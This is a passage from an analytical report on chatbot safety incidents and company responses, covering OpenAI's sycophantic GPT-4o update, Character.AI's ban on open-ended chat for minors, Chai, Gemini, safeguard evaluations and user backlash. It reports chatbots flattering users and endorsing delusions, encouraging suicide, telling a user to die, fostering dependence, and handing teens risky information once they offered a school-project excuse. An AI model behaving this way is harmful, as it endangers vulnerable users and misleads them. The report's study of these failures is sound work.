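OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at the time at about 500 million. Complaints spread over the weekend. According to VentureBeat (2025), users, AI experts and former executives said the model flattered people excessively and supported delusions.

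OpenAI changed and then withdrew its GPT-4o update without being ordered to by a court or regulator. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. This quick change removed much of the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that free users got the old version first, followed by paying users.

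OpenAI later explained how the update had got through its checks:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none of those that decided a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, whose work wasn't yet part of the launch process.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions, including ones about suicide.
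- Staff who tried the model by hand had mixed impressions. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, though nobody identified sycophancy as the trouble.
- A small group of ordinary users received the update in a trial, and the results suggested that they liked it.

The company followed the trial results despite its testers' unease, and has since called this "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor way to detect flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had helped train the update. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would score well. The testers' vague discomfort was better evidence because it didn't depend on whether users liked the flattery.

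OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with behavior or personality block a launch, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update beforehand because it had expected the change to be subtle. Unlike Microsoft in 2016, which blamed users, OpenAI blamed its own process. Blaming users would have been hard, since they were getting flattery without asking for it.

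### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. The service lets people talk to a huge range of characters, most of them created by users. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

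In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures and failed to respond adequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. On the day she filed, the company made changes aimed at stopping minors from having sexual conversations with characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The changes did not limit how long minors could chat.

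More lawsuits followed, along with reports of disturbing characters, including ones based on dead children. On October 29, 2025, about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that minors would get two hours of chat a day at first, then less each week. They would keep other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The company would introduce a system for estimating users' ages.

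Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and regulators' questions. Futurism noted that the company's announcement never mentioned the lawsuits. Sherwood News, in a story about upset teenagers, quoted the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as saying that it "wasn't a very hard decision". Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban but told Nolan that the company hadn't addressed how suddenly losing the characters might affect young people who depended on them. She added that the features that encourage dependence were still in place for adults.

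The ban was still voluntary, so a new owner could undo it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that a coalition of attorneys general told the court any sale must address child safety and age checks. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI said the transfer would not include minors' accounts and data.

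### Why one restriction took a year

None of the seven cases follows the whole sequence. Microsoft withdrew Tay first and explained itself afterward. OpenAI issued a patch and then a rollback, and did not blame anyone else. Meta never withdrew BlenderBot 3 in response to the criticism.

| Case | From publicity to action | What the company removed | Did it return? | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
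| Tay | Less than a day | The chatbot | Briefly, by accident | Users, press |
| BlenderBot 3 | No withdrawal | Nothing | Not applicable | Press |
| Galactica | Two days after launch | Public demonstration | No, but the model stayed downloadable | Scientists |
| Bing | One day after the column | Long conversations | Largely, within five weeks | Users, press |
| Tessa | About a day | The chatbot | No | One user's post |
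| GPT-4o | Two to three days | The update | No; the older version replaced it | Users, experts |
| Character.AI | 12 months to the announcement, 13 to the full ban | Open-ended chat for minors | No | Press, lawsuits, regulators |

Whether a chatbot was a free experiment or a product that people paid for or loved only partly explains how readily companies restricted or withdrew it. Tay and Galactica were free experiments that were withdrawn, but BlenderBot 3 was also a free experiment and stayed available. OpenAI reversed the ChatGPT update within days, even though ChatGPT had paying subscribers and hundreds of millions of users. Among the cases here, only Character.AI's restriction and Meta's pause on teenagers' access to AI characters took months. Meta's pause came five months after the Reuters reports.

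Lost revenue is a more specific explanation for Character.AI's delay. At the time of the ban, eWeek reported that the service had about 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18, and revenue at a rate of $50 million a year. If minors brought in a proportionate share, banning them from the service entirely would have cost about $5 million a year, and the actual ban left them some features. That loss would matter to a company that was already losing money, but it hardly seems enough to explain a year's delay. The true cost may have been higher, because the 10% figure relied on the ages users gave, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false one.

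It is unclear whether the ban contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy. The company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and these could include the ban. But it also told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

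How easily each company could reverse a change better explains how it responded. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore. Microsoft could cap the length of Bing's conversations by changing a number, and could change it back when users complained. Character.AI's earlier versions had also allowed long, intimate conversations with minors, so it couldn't restore one to fix the problem. It needed a better way to identify minors and something else for them to do. It had been adding alternatives for months, including interactive storylines in June 2025 and a social feed in August, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

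Even so, Character.AI could probably have introduced a limit like the two-hour one much sooner, in October 2024. The two-hour limit began on the day of the announcement, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of The Verge's report. So the company didn't need to finish its new age checks before limiting users who had said they were minors.

A company's response seems to depend more on what it would give up than on whether users pay. Microsoft didn't want Tay to be racist or Bing to profess love, and OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to endorse delusions, so fixing these faults brought each product closer to what its maker intended. Character.AI offered long conversations with a favorite character, so restricting them meant taking the product away from users who were often devoted to it. Such users can object strongly, as Replika's did when it removed erotic role-play and OpenAI's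 did when it later retired GPT-4o.

Pressure from officials may have determined the timing of the ban. Garcia's lawsuit produced changes within a day, but they did not restrict open-ended chat. The ban came two months after 44 attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies, and while the FTC was examining how seven of those companies, including Character.AI, affected children. Character.AI cited regulators' questions, but it was still fighting the lawsuits and had reason not to mention them. Its statement is therefore only weak evidence that regulators mattered more than the lawsuits.

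## How companies added safeguards, and how well they worked

Companies that keep a chatbot running after an incident usually add safeguards. These can check what users write, change what the model replies, limit who may use the product, or bring in another person. Early responses by Chai and Google show how much a single fix can miss.

### Chai's crisis message

The Belgian man whose death became public in March 2023 was a health researcher in his thirties with a wife and young children. La Libre, the newspaper that broke the story, called him Pierre and his wife Claire. Over about two years he had grown more anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family. He spent six weeks confiding in Eliza, the default character on Chai, an app for chatting with invented personalities such as a "possessive girlfriend".

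Claire gave La Libre the logs of Pierre's chats with the chatbot Eliza. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that Eliza told Pierre his wife and children were dead and wrote, "I feel that you love me more than her." He began asking whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself. According to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), the chatbot seemed to encourage the idea. Claire believes he would still be alive without Eliza. The logs support her belief but can't prove it, because he also had a history of psychological difficulties.

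De Standaard, another Belgian newspaper, tried the app before Chai changed it. Its reporters created a character and pretended to be depressed. The character tried a few times to cheer them up, then told them to go ahead if they wanted to die. The app never suggested that they seek help, but it repeatedly prompted them to buy a subscription for €14 a month. The newspaper sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, who replied that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later, he sent a screenshot of a new warning that pointed users to an aid organization when they mentioned suicide.

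William Beauchamp, another founder, told Vice that the company had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death. Chai supplied an example in which a user asked a character what it thought of suicide and was referred to a hotline. But when Vice's reporters directly asked the app for help dying by suicide, it still described methods.

Chai added its warning below the character's reply without changing the reply. The character's manner came from the company's own training, which Rialan said had made the model "more emotional, fun and engaging". Changing that manner would have changed what the app's 5 million users came for.

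### Google's reply about Gemini

On November 13, 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults. When he asked it to verify a fact, it replied with a message addressed to "you, human" that included the words "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed" and ended with a request that he die. His sister, sitting next to him, said they were both "thoroughly freaked out", according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

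Google told CBS that large language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it was acting to prevent similar ones, the Inquirer reported in *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*. "Non-sensical" was a poor description, because every sentence in Gemini's message was clear and its cruel remark about being a burden on society was related to the conversation's topic, aging. CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI* reported that Reddy wanted such tools "held responsible".

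A crisis message like Chai's would not have helped Reddy, because he had written nothing about self-harm that could trigger one. Only a check on the model's output could have stopped the reply he received.

### How each safeguard works

OpenAI's safeguards are the best documented, partly because the company has described them repeatedly since August 2025. First, it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and refer suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Training makes such replies likely but not certain, and they become less reliable in long conversations. Even a correct referral may not achieve much. Mehrotra, a doctor who co-wrote a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, complained that they mostly "put it right back on the person", whereas a doctor has a duty to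 intervene (DRG News (2025)).

The second safeguard is the classifier, a separate program that scores text for signs of danger. The system blocks replies that a classifier flags as breaking ChatGPT's safety rules, with stricter limits for minors. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that some harmful replies had got through, usually because the classifier had rated them as less serious than they were.

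Suicidal users are also hard to detect accurately because few messages show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% do, or 500 in every million. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. With a higher threshold, the classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

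Flagging a message also helps only if the company acts on the flag. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that OpenAI's system flagged about 370 of his messages for self-harm, according to Daily Citizen's *ChatGPT ‘Coached’ 16-Yr-Old Boy to Commit Suicide, Parents Allege*. At the time, OpenAI sent threats against other people to human reviewers, who could alert the police. It did not report self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

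Since September 2025, ChatGPT has also switched some flagged emotional conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI uses them because, in tests cited in its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), they followed safety rules more consistently and were harder to trick. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and happened message by message. If the system misses the warning signs in a message, the model the user chose still answers it.

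Age prediction is meant to identify minors who haven't given their real age. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated users' ages from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active and the age they stated. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that the company defaults to "a safer experience" when it is unsure, and that adults can restore full access with a selfie. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the version for teenagers. Classing minors as adults is the more dangerous error. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the system at times made this error with about 12% of minors. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million children.

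OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29, 2025. They take effect only after a parent invites a teenager to link their accounts and the teenager accepts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory, voice or image generation. If the teenager unlinks the accounts, ChatGPT notifies the parent. Linking also turns on alerts for possible self-harm. When software detects it, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and if they see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI warns in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that the protections are "not foolproof". An alert can fail if the family never linked accounts, the software misses the signs, or the reviewer judges them too mild.

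The simplest safeguard is the break reminder, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to interrupt long sessions. California's companion chatbot law now requires such reminders for minors. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change the model's next reply, and a user who depends on the chatbot can keep chatting.

### OpenAI's figures

On October 27, 2025, two months after admitting that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. It counted any response that didn't fully comply with its own written guides to desired behavior, including small lapses as well as dangerous ones. To measure the change, OpenAI estimated the rate of these responses in real conversations, asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 responses, and had software grade the model on over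 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic.

| Topic | Cut in bad responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Cut found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good responses in automated test, August's GPT-5 → update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% → 92% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% → 97% |

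The real-use figures are the most relevant but the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI gave only the percentage reduction. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The automated test results include starting rates, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, so they don't represent ordinary use.

The clinicians found much smaller gains than the automated test did. On psychosis and mania, bad responses fell by about 89% in the automated test, from 73% to 8%, but by 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians were also comparing the update with an older model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said in August that the first GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If both figures are right, the update itself cut poor responses by at most a further 19% or so, since 0.61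 ÷ 0.75 is roughly 0.81. This is only a rough check because the measurements used different conversations. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, which could easily make the automated results look too good.

The clinicians' ratings have limits too. Experts agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed at random.

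OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, but a later result makes it hard to see this as a general solution. In May 2026 the company introduced safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. They supply missing context, since a question that looks harmless by itself may mean something else from a person who mentioned suicide the day before.

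OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the accompanying updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI again left out the starting rates, but the rate in long conversations can't have exceeded two-thirds, or a 50% increase would have pushed it over 100%. The tests were especially hard because the risk emerged only gradually, as it also did in the conversations that led to lawsuits.

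Outside evidence is mixed. The DelusionEval study found less delusional content from GPT-5.4 than from GPT-4o, but worse handling of self-harm when a model was given more of the earlier conversation.

### Tests by outsiders

In August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about getting drunk or high and about hiding eating disorders. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behavior but gave them the information when they said it was for a presentation or a school project, according to Fortune (2025). With little prompting, it also wrote suicide letters addressed to parents, siblings and friends. The test showed that a child could get around the safeguards with an ordinary excuse, but because the researchers were looking for failures, it is weak evidence of how often children encountered them.

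In Mehrotra's study, from the research institute RAND, researchers asked several chatbots questions about suicide. They acknowledged that they had not tested exchanges of more than one turn. Single questions make it easy to compare products fairly, but they leave out the long conversations where OpenAI had found its safeguards weakest.

The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes tests that continued past the first reply, using companion characters and a user who wanted to stop taking antidepressants. At first the characters discouraged stopping abruptly, so a test of only the first reply would have passed them. Two of them eventually supported the user in tapering off under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personalized plans, and one urged the user to disregard a doctor's advice.

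Mental health apps can be just as unreliable. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested five of them with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Two, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests, leaving more than 3 million users without an explanation. Two others, Alongside and Sonar, which schools provide, did far better. When testers simulated a psychiatric crisis, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Mental Health Apps*.

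### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. It adds settings, instructions and classifiers to ordinary ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger default protections, new parental alerts about eating disorders, and a chatbot that will not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Some of these rules extend the principles for under-18s that OpenAI published in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

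Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for more than 4,000 in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it tests but says it controls its own findings. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on its parental controls, which a Common Sense Media director called "a good starting point" in 2025.

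ChatGPT seems to have improved most at refusing to supply dangerous material. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that it generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and refused sexual or romantic role-play. This was a marked change from what the Center for Countering Digital Hate found a year earlier, although the two groups used different prompts.

ChatGPT was much worse at recognizing when a teenager needed help. After the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought it should have referred the user to crisis support. Fowler (2026) reports on behalf of the institute, in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, that the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch for prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for crisis support. The share that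 pointed to a particular medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, but ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to an adult they trusted.

Chance could easily produce a ten-point drop if the reviewers had marked 100 prompts in each round, but would be unlikely to if they had marked 500. Other changes to ChatGPT between the two rounds may also have contributed. OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline messages reaching under-18s during the period. Both findings could be correct, because the institute used the same prompts in both rounds, while OpenAI counted messages in real use, where the number also depends on what teenagers bring up.

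ChatGPT's parental alerts mostly failed in testing. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering one. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) covers one part of the testing. Fowler counts four alerts in all of it, each from an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute suspects that the system responds more to a history of such conversations than to the severity of any one message. If so, it would miss a teenager who confides in ChatGPT for the first time, as testers did on the new accounts.

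OpenAI objected that many of the tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. That is a fair criticism of those tests, but Fowler says alerts also failed well after that period. The delay is also a weakness, since a worried parent might set up the controls on the evening they are needed. Based on the two school apps, fast human contact seems possible, but OpenAI would have to provide it for far more users and sort through far more false alarms.

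Emotional dependence also remained a problem. The institute found that the new mode did no better than the old one in conversations about friendship. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, the chatbot answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

The testers also checked whether ChatGPT would notice children using adult accounts. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts that mentioned things like starting puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, so a one-week test can't show that the system never works. During the wait, the company gives users some extra protection, but less than in ChatGPT for Teens. A 13-year-old who signs up with a false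 birth date could therefore spend two weeks without the full safeguards, even after telling the chatbot their real age.

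## How the public and the users reacted

Critics of ChatGPT for Teens wanted stronger protection, but when a company restricts a chatbot, some users ask for the old version back. These users are a small minority, and their reactions can differ greatly from those of the general public and even of most chatbot users.

### What pollsters found

American voters already supported limits on minors' use of companion chatbots before the best-known cases of 2025. *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents a poll of more than 2,000 registered voters from mid-February 2025, four months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. In the poll, 82% agreed that under-16s should be "prohibited from accessing AI chatbots designed to form romantic or erotic relationships", and 68% agreed strongly. The poll also found that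 61% thought it unacceptable for companies to offer such chatbots to users in general.

Support for lawsuits is even higher. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, 90% of respondents said families should have the right to sue an AI company if its products had "contributed to harms" to their child, such as addiction or suicide. The wording makes it easy to say yes because it presupposes that the product contributed to the harm, which the two sides in a lawsuit usually dispute.

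Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. That lack of confidence was more common among Democrats (74%) than Republicans (61%). In the same survey, 59% doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly.

No pollster appears to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after a publicized death, so it is unclear whether any single case changed opinion. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* (2026) comes closest, because it repeated a question. Concern had risen by spring 2026, but by then Americans had heard about many deaths, lawsuits and new products. Support for protecting minors had already reached 82% in early 2025, so it had little room to grow.

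### More people kept using chatbots

Chatbot use grew despite public concern. Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, a period that included the Setzer and Raine lawsuits. About a quarter of adults now use them every day. Some of the increase since 2024 may come from a change in the survey, because Pew previously asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they used them.

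ChatGPT had more than 700 million users in early August 2025, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025). Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI later that month, and by December ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users. Growth slowed from roughly 57 million new users a month between January and August to about 37 million a month afterward, but these figures are rounded, and growth usually slows once a product has so many users.

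Use of companion apps is harder to track. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gave Character.AI 28 million active users, while eWeek put the figure at about 20 million a month in October 2025. People may have left after the lawsuits, or the two sources may only have counted differently. The way of counting matters a great deal. De Freitas and colleagues gave Replika 2.5 million active users, but *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 30 million registered ones.

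Surveys disagree about how many people use chatbots for companionship. One in ten adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer said they did so for companionship. Yet about a quarter of the 4,031 people screened for Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Companion Poll* (2026) qualified as companion users, as did 36% of those aged 18 to 29. The poll's definition of companionship was probably broader than Pew's. Only 6% of Americans told YouGov that they could definitely or probably have a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

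Teenagers' use was also high soon after the Raine lawsuit. Pew Research Center began surveying 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 about a month later, on September 25, 2025. Some 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily, according to Courthouse News Service (2026). Pew found that their most common uses were looking for information (57%) and schoolwork (54%). This was the first time Pew had measured how often teenagers used AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, so the survey can't show whether any of them had cut back.

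People can use a chatbot for homework or recipes and want to keep romantic ones away from children without contradicting themselves. But these people put little commercial pressure on companies, since they keep using the products.

### Replika and erotic role-play

Replika's users reacted much more strongly when they lost a feature. In early February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, the app's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. When users tried to flirt or have sexual conversations as before, their companions replied, "let's change the subject".

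About half of Replika's users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with their companion. Erotic role-play was a paid feature, with subscriptions costing $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Some users described their companions as "lobotomized", according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), and others said they felt rejected or heartbroken. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines.

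On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users who had joined before February 1 return to the old version, which allowed erotic role-play. People who had joined later didn't get that choice.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February 2023:

| Measure | Before February 3 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
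| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers found no comparable rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very likely caused the anger. The evidence on mental health is weaker. The share of posts with mental health terms rose fivefold, but from only four posts, and upset users may have posted more than contented ones. The software that sorted posts by emotion also made mistakes. Of 100 posts labeled sad that the researchers read, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of a Replika.

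*Alignment Is Not Enough* presents the fivefold rise as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit posts can't establish causation. Their causal evidence comes from an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the scenario also let users return to the old version, the score after a cold update was 39. People may not predict their own grief accurately, but the result suggests that Luka's partial reversal would have eased some of the distress and left much of it.

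### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. This was mainly a product upgrade, although OpenAI also said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Many users found GPT-5 cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Other users announced that they had canceled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On August 8, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to offer older models.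 Altman later admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users also resented having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. With only 31 posts, the exact difference is uncertain.

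On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. News reports put this at about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 850 million weekly users, the number was about 850,000. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

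One of them was a woman in Michigan whom the BBC called Rae. She had begun using ChatGPT for diet and skincare advice after a divorce, and came to regard its character Barry as her husband. The Star's *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), a reprint of the BBC's report, describes how Barry encouraged her to go out and to contact relatives she hadn't spoken to in years. She found a newer model "really rude". She and Barry then built a replacement on another platform, but she said the replacement was not quite the same.

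The BBC heard from 41 people who were mourning GPT-4o. Twelve said it had helped them with learning disabilities, autism or ADHD in ways that other chatbots couldn't. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that other users tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for software developers. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available there, but Wu notes that on February 17 it removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT.

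A petition to bring GPT-4o back had 21,900 signatures by mid-February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the model's final retirement. Despite the campaign, OpenAI did not bring the model back this time.

The number of protests therefore doesn't explain why the two outcomes differed. In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly removed ChatGPT's default model. Before retiring it in February 2026, the company gave two weeks' notice, and most users had already switched to other models. By then, GPT-4o was also the subject of at least nine US lawsuits, two of which alleged that it had coached teenagers into suicide. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the lawsuits, but they gave the company another reason to retire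 the model.

Fewer people also took part in the campaign than the number of posts suggests. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, and those Lai studied came from only 381. Relationships were an important reason for wanting to keep GPT-4o, but not the only one. Among the posts that gave a reason, Wu found that 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights.

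### How much distress restrictions cause

Replika's change seems to have hurt users more than the switch to GPT-5 did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which Replika's users expressed greater sadness and more often wrote that they had lost their companion entirely. This is plausible because Replika's companions had begun rejecting advances they used to accept.

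A study by Do and colleagues examined 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on the platforms' Reddit forums rose immediately afterward. Several kinds of distress rose more when a company removed features that supported users' relationships with their chatbots, or gave users little help with the transition. Except where users lost access completely, the researchers included only changes for which they had evidence of a bad reaction from users, so the results can't show how much distress a typical restriction causes.

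Restrictions meant to protect minors can also hurt some of them. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that several users described Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s as "absolute hell", though the paper calls the ban much needed. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of altered or lost companions and tentatively concludes that users' reactions resemble those to a breakup. These studies can't settle whether a restriction does more harm than good, because they record users' distress at a loss but not the harm that others avoided.

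### Why companies hear one side first

A company that restricts a chatbot soon hears from users who object. Luka faced hundreds of posts about refunds within four weeks, and OpenAI saw users cancel subscriptions within days. The people who benefit are much harder to identify. If a restriction slightly reduced suicides, normal variation would hide the drop, and nobody could name the people who had survived because of it. Most of them wouldn't know the restriction had helped them, so they would have no reason to defend it.

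This gives companies a reason to delay or weaken restrictions, even when most of the public would approve of them. Most voters who want to keep romantic chatbots away from under-16s don't subscribe to companion apps, so they can't press companies by cancelling. Bereaved families can apply some pressure, as parents did when they testified to Congress in 2025, and their lawsuits could make it expensive to leave a chatbot unchanged, but this pressure usually comes only after someone has died.

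Companies can reduce the anger without abandoning a restriction. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they had advance warning that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Letting existing users keep the old version also helps, but it leaves the most attached users with the product the company has decided to change. After the first protest, OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-4o for another six months.

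## Orders and fines from data protection and online safety regulators

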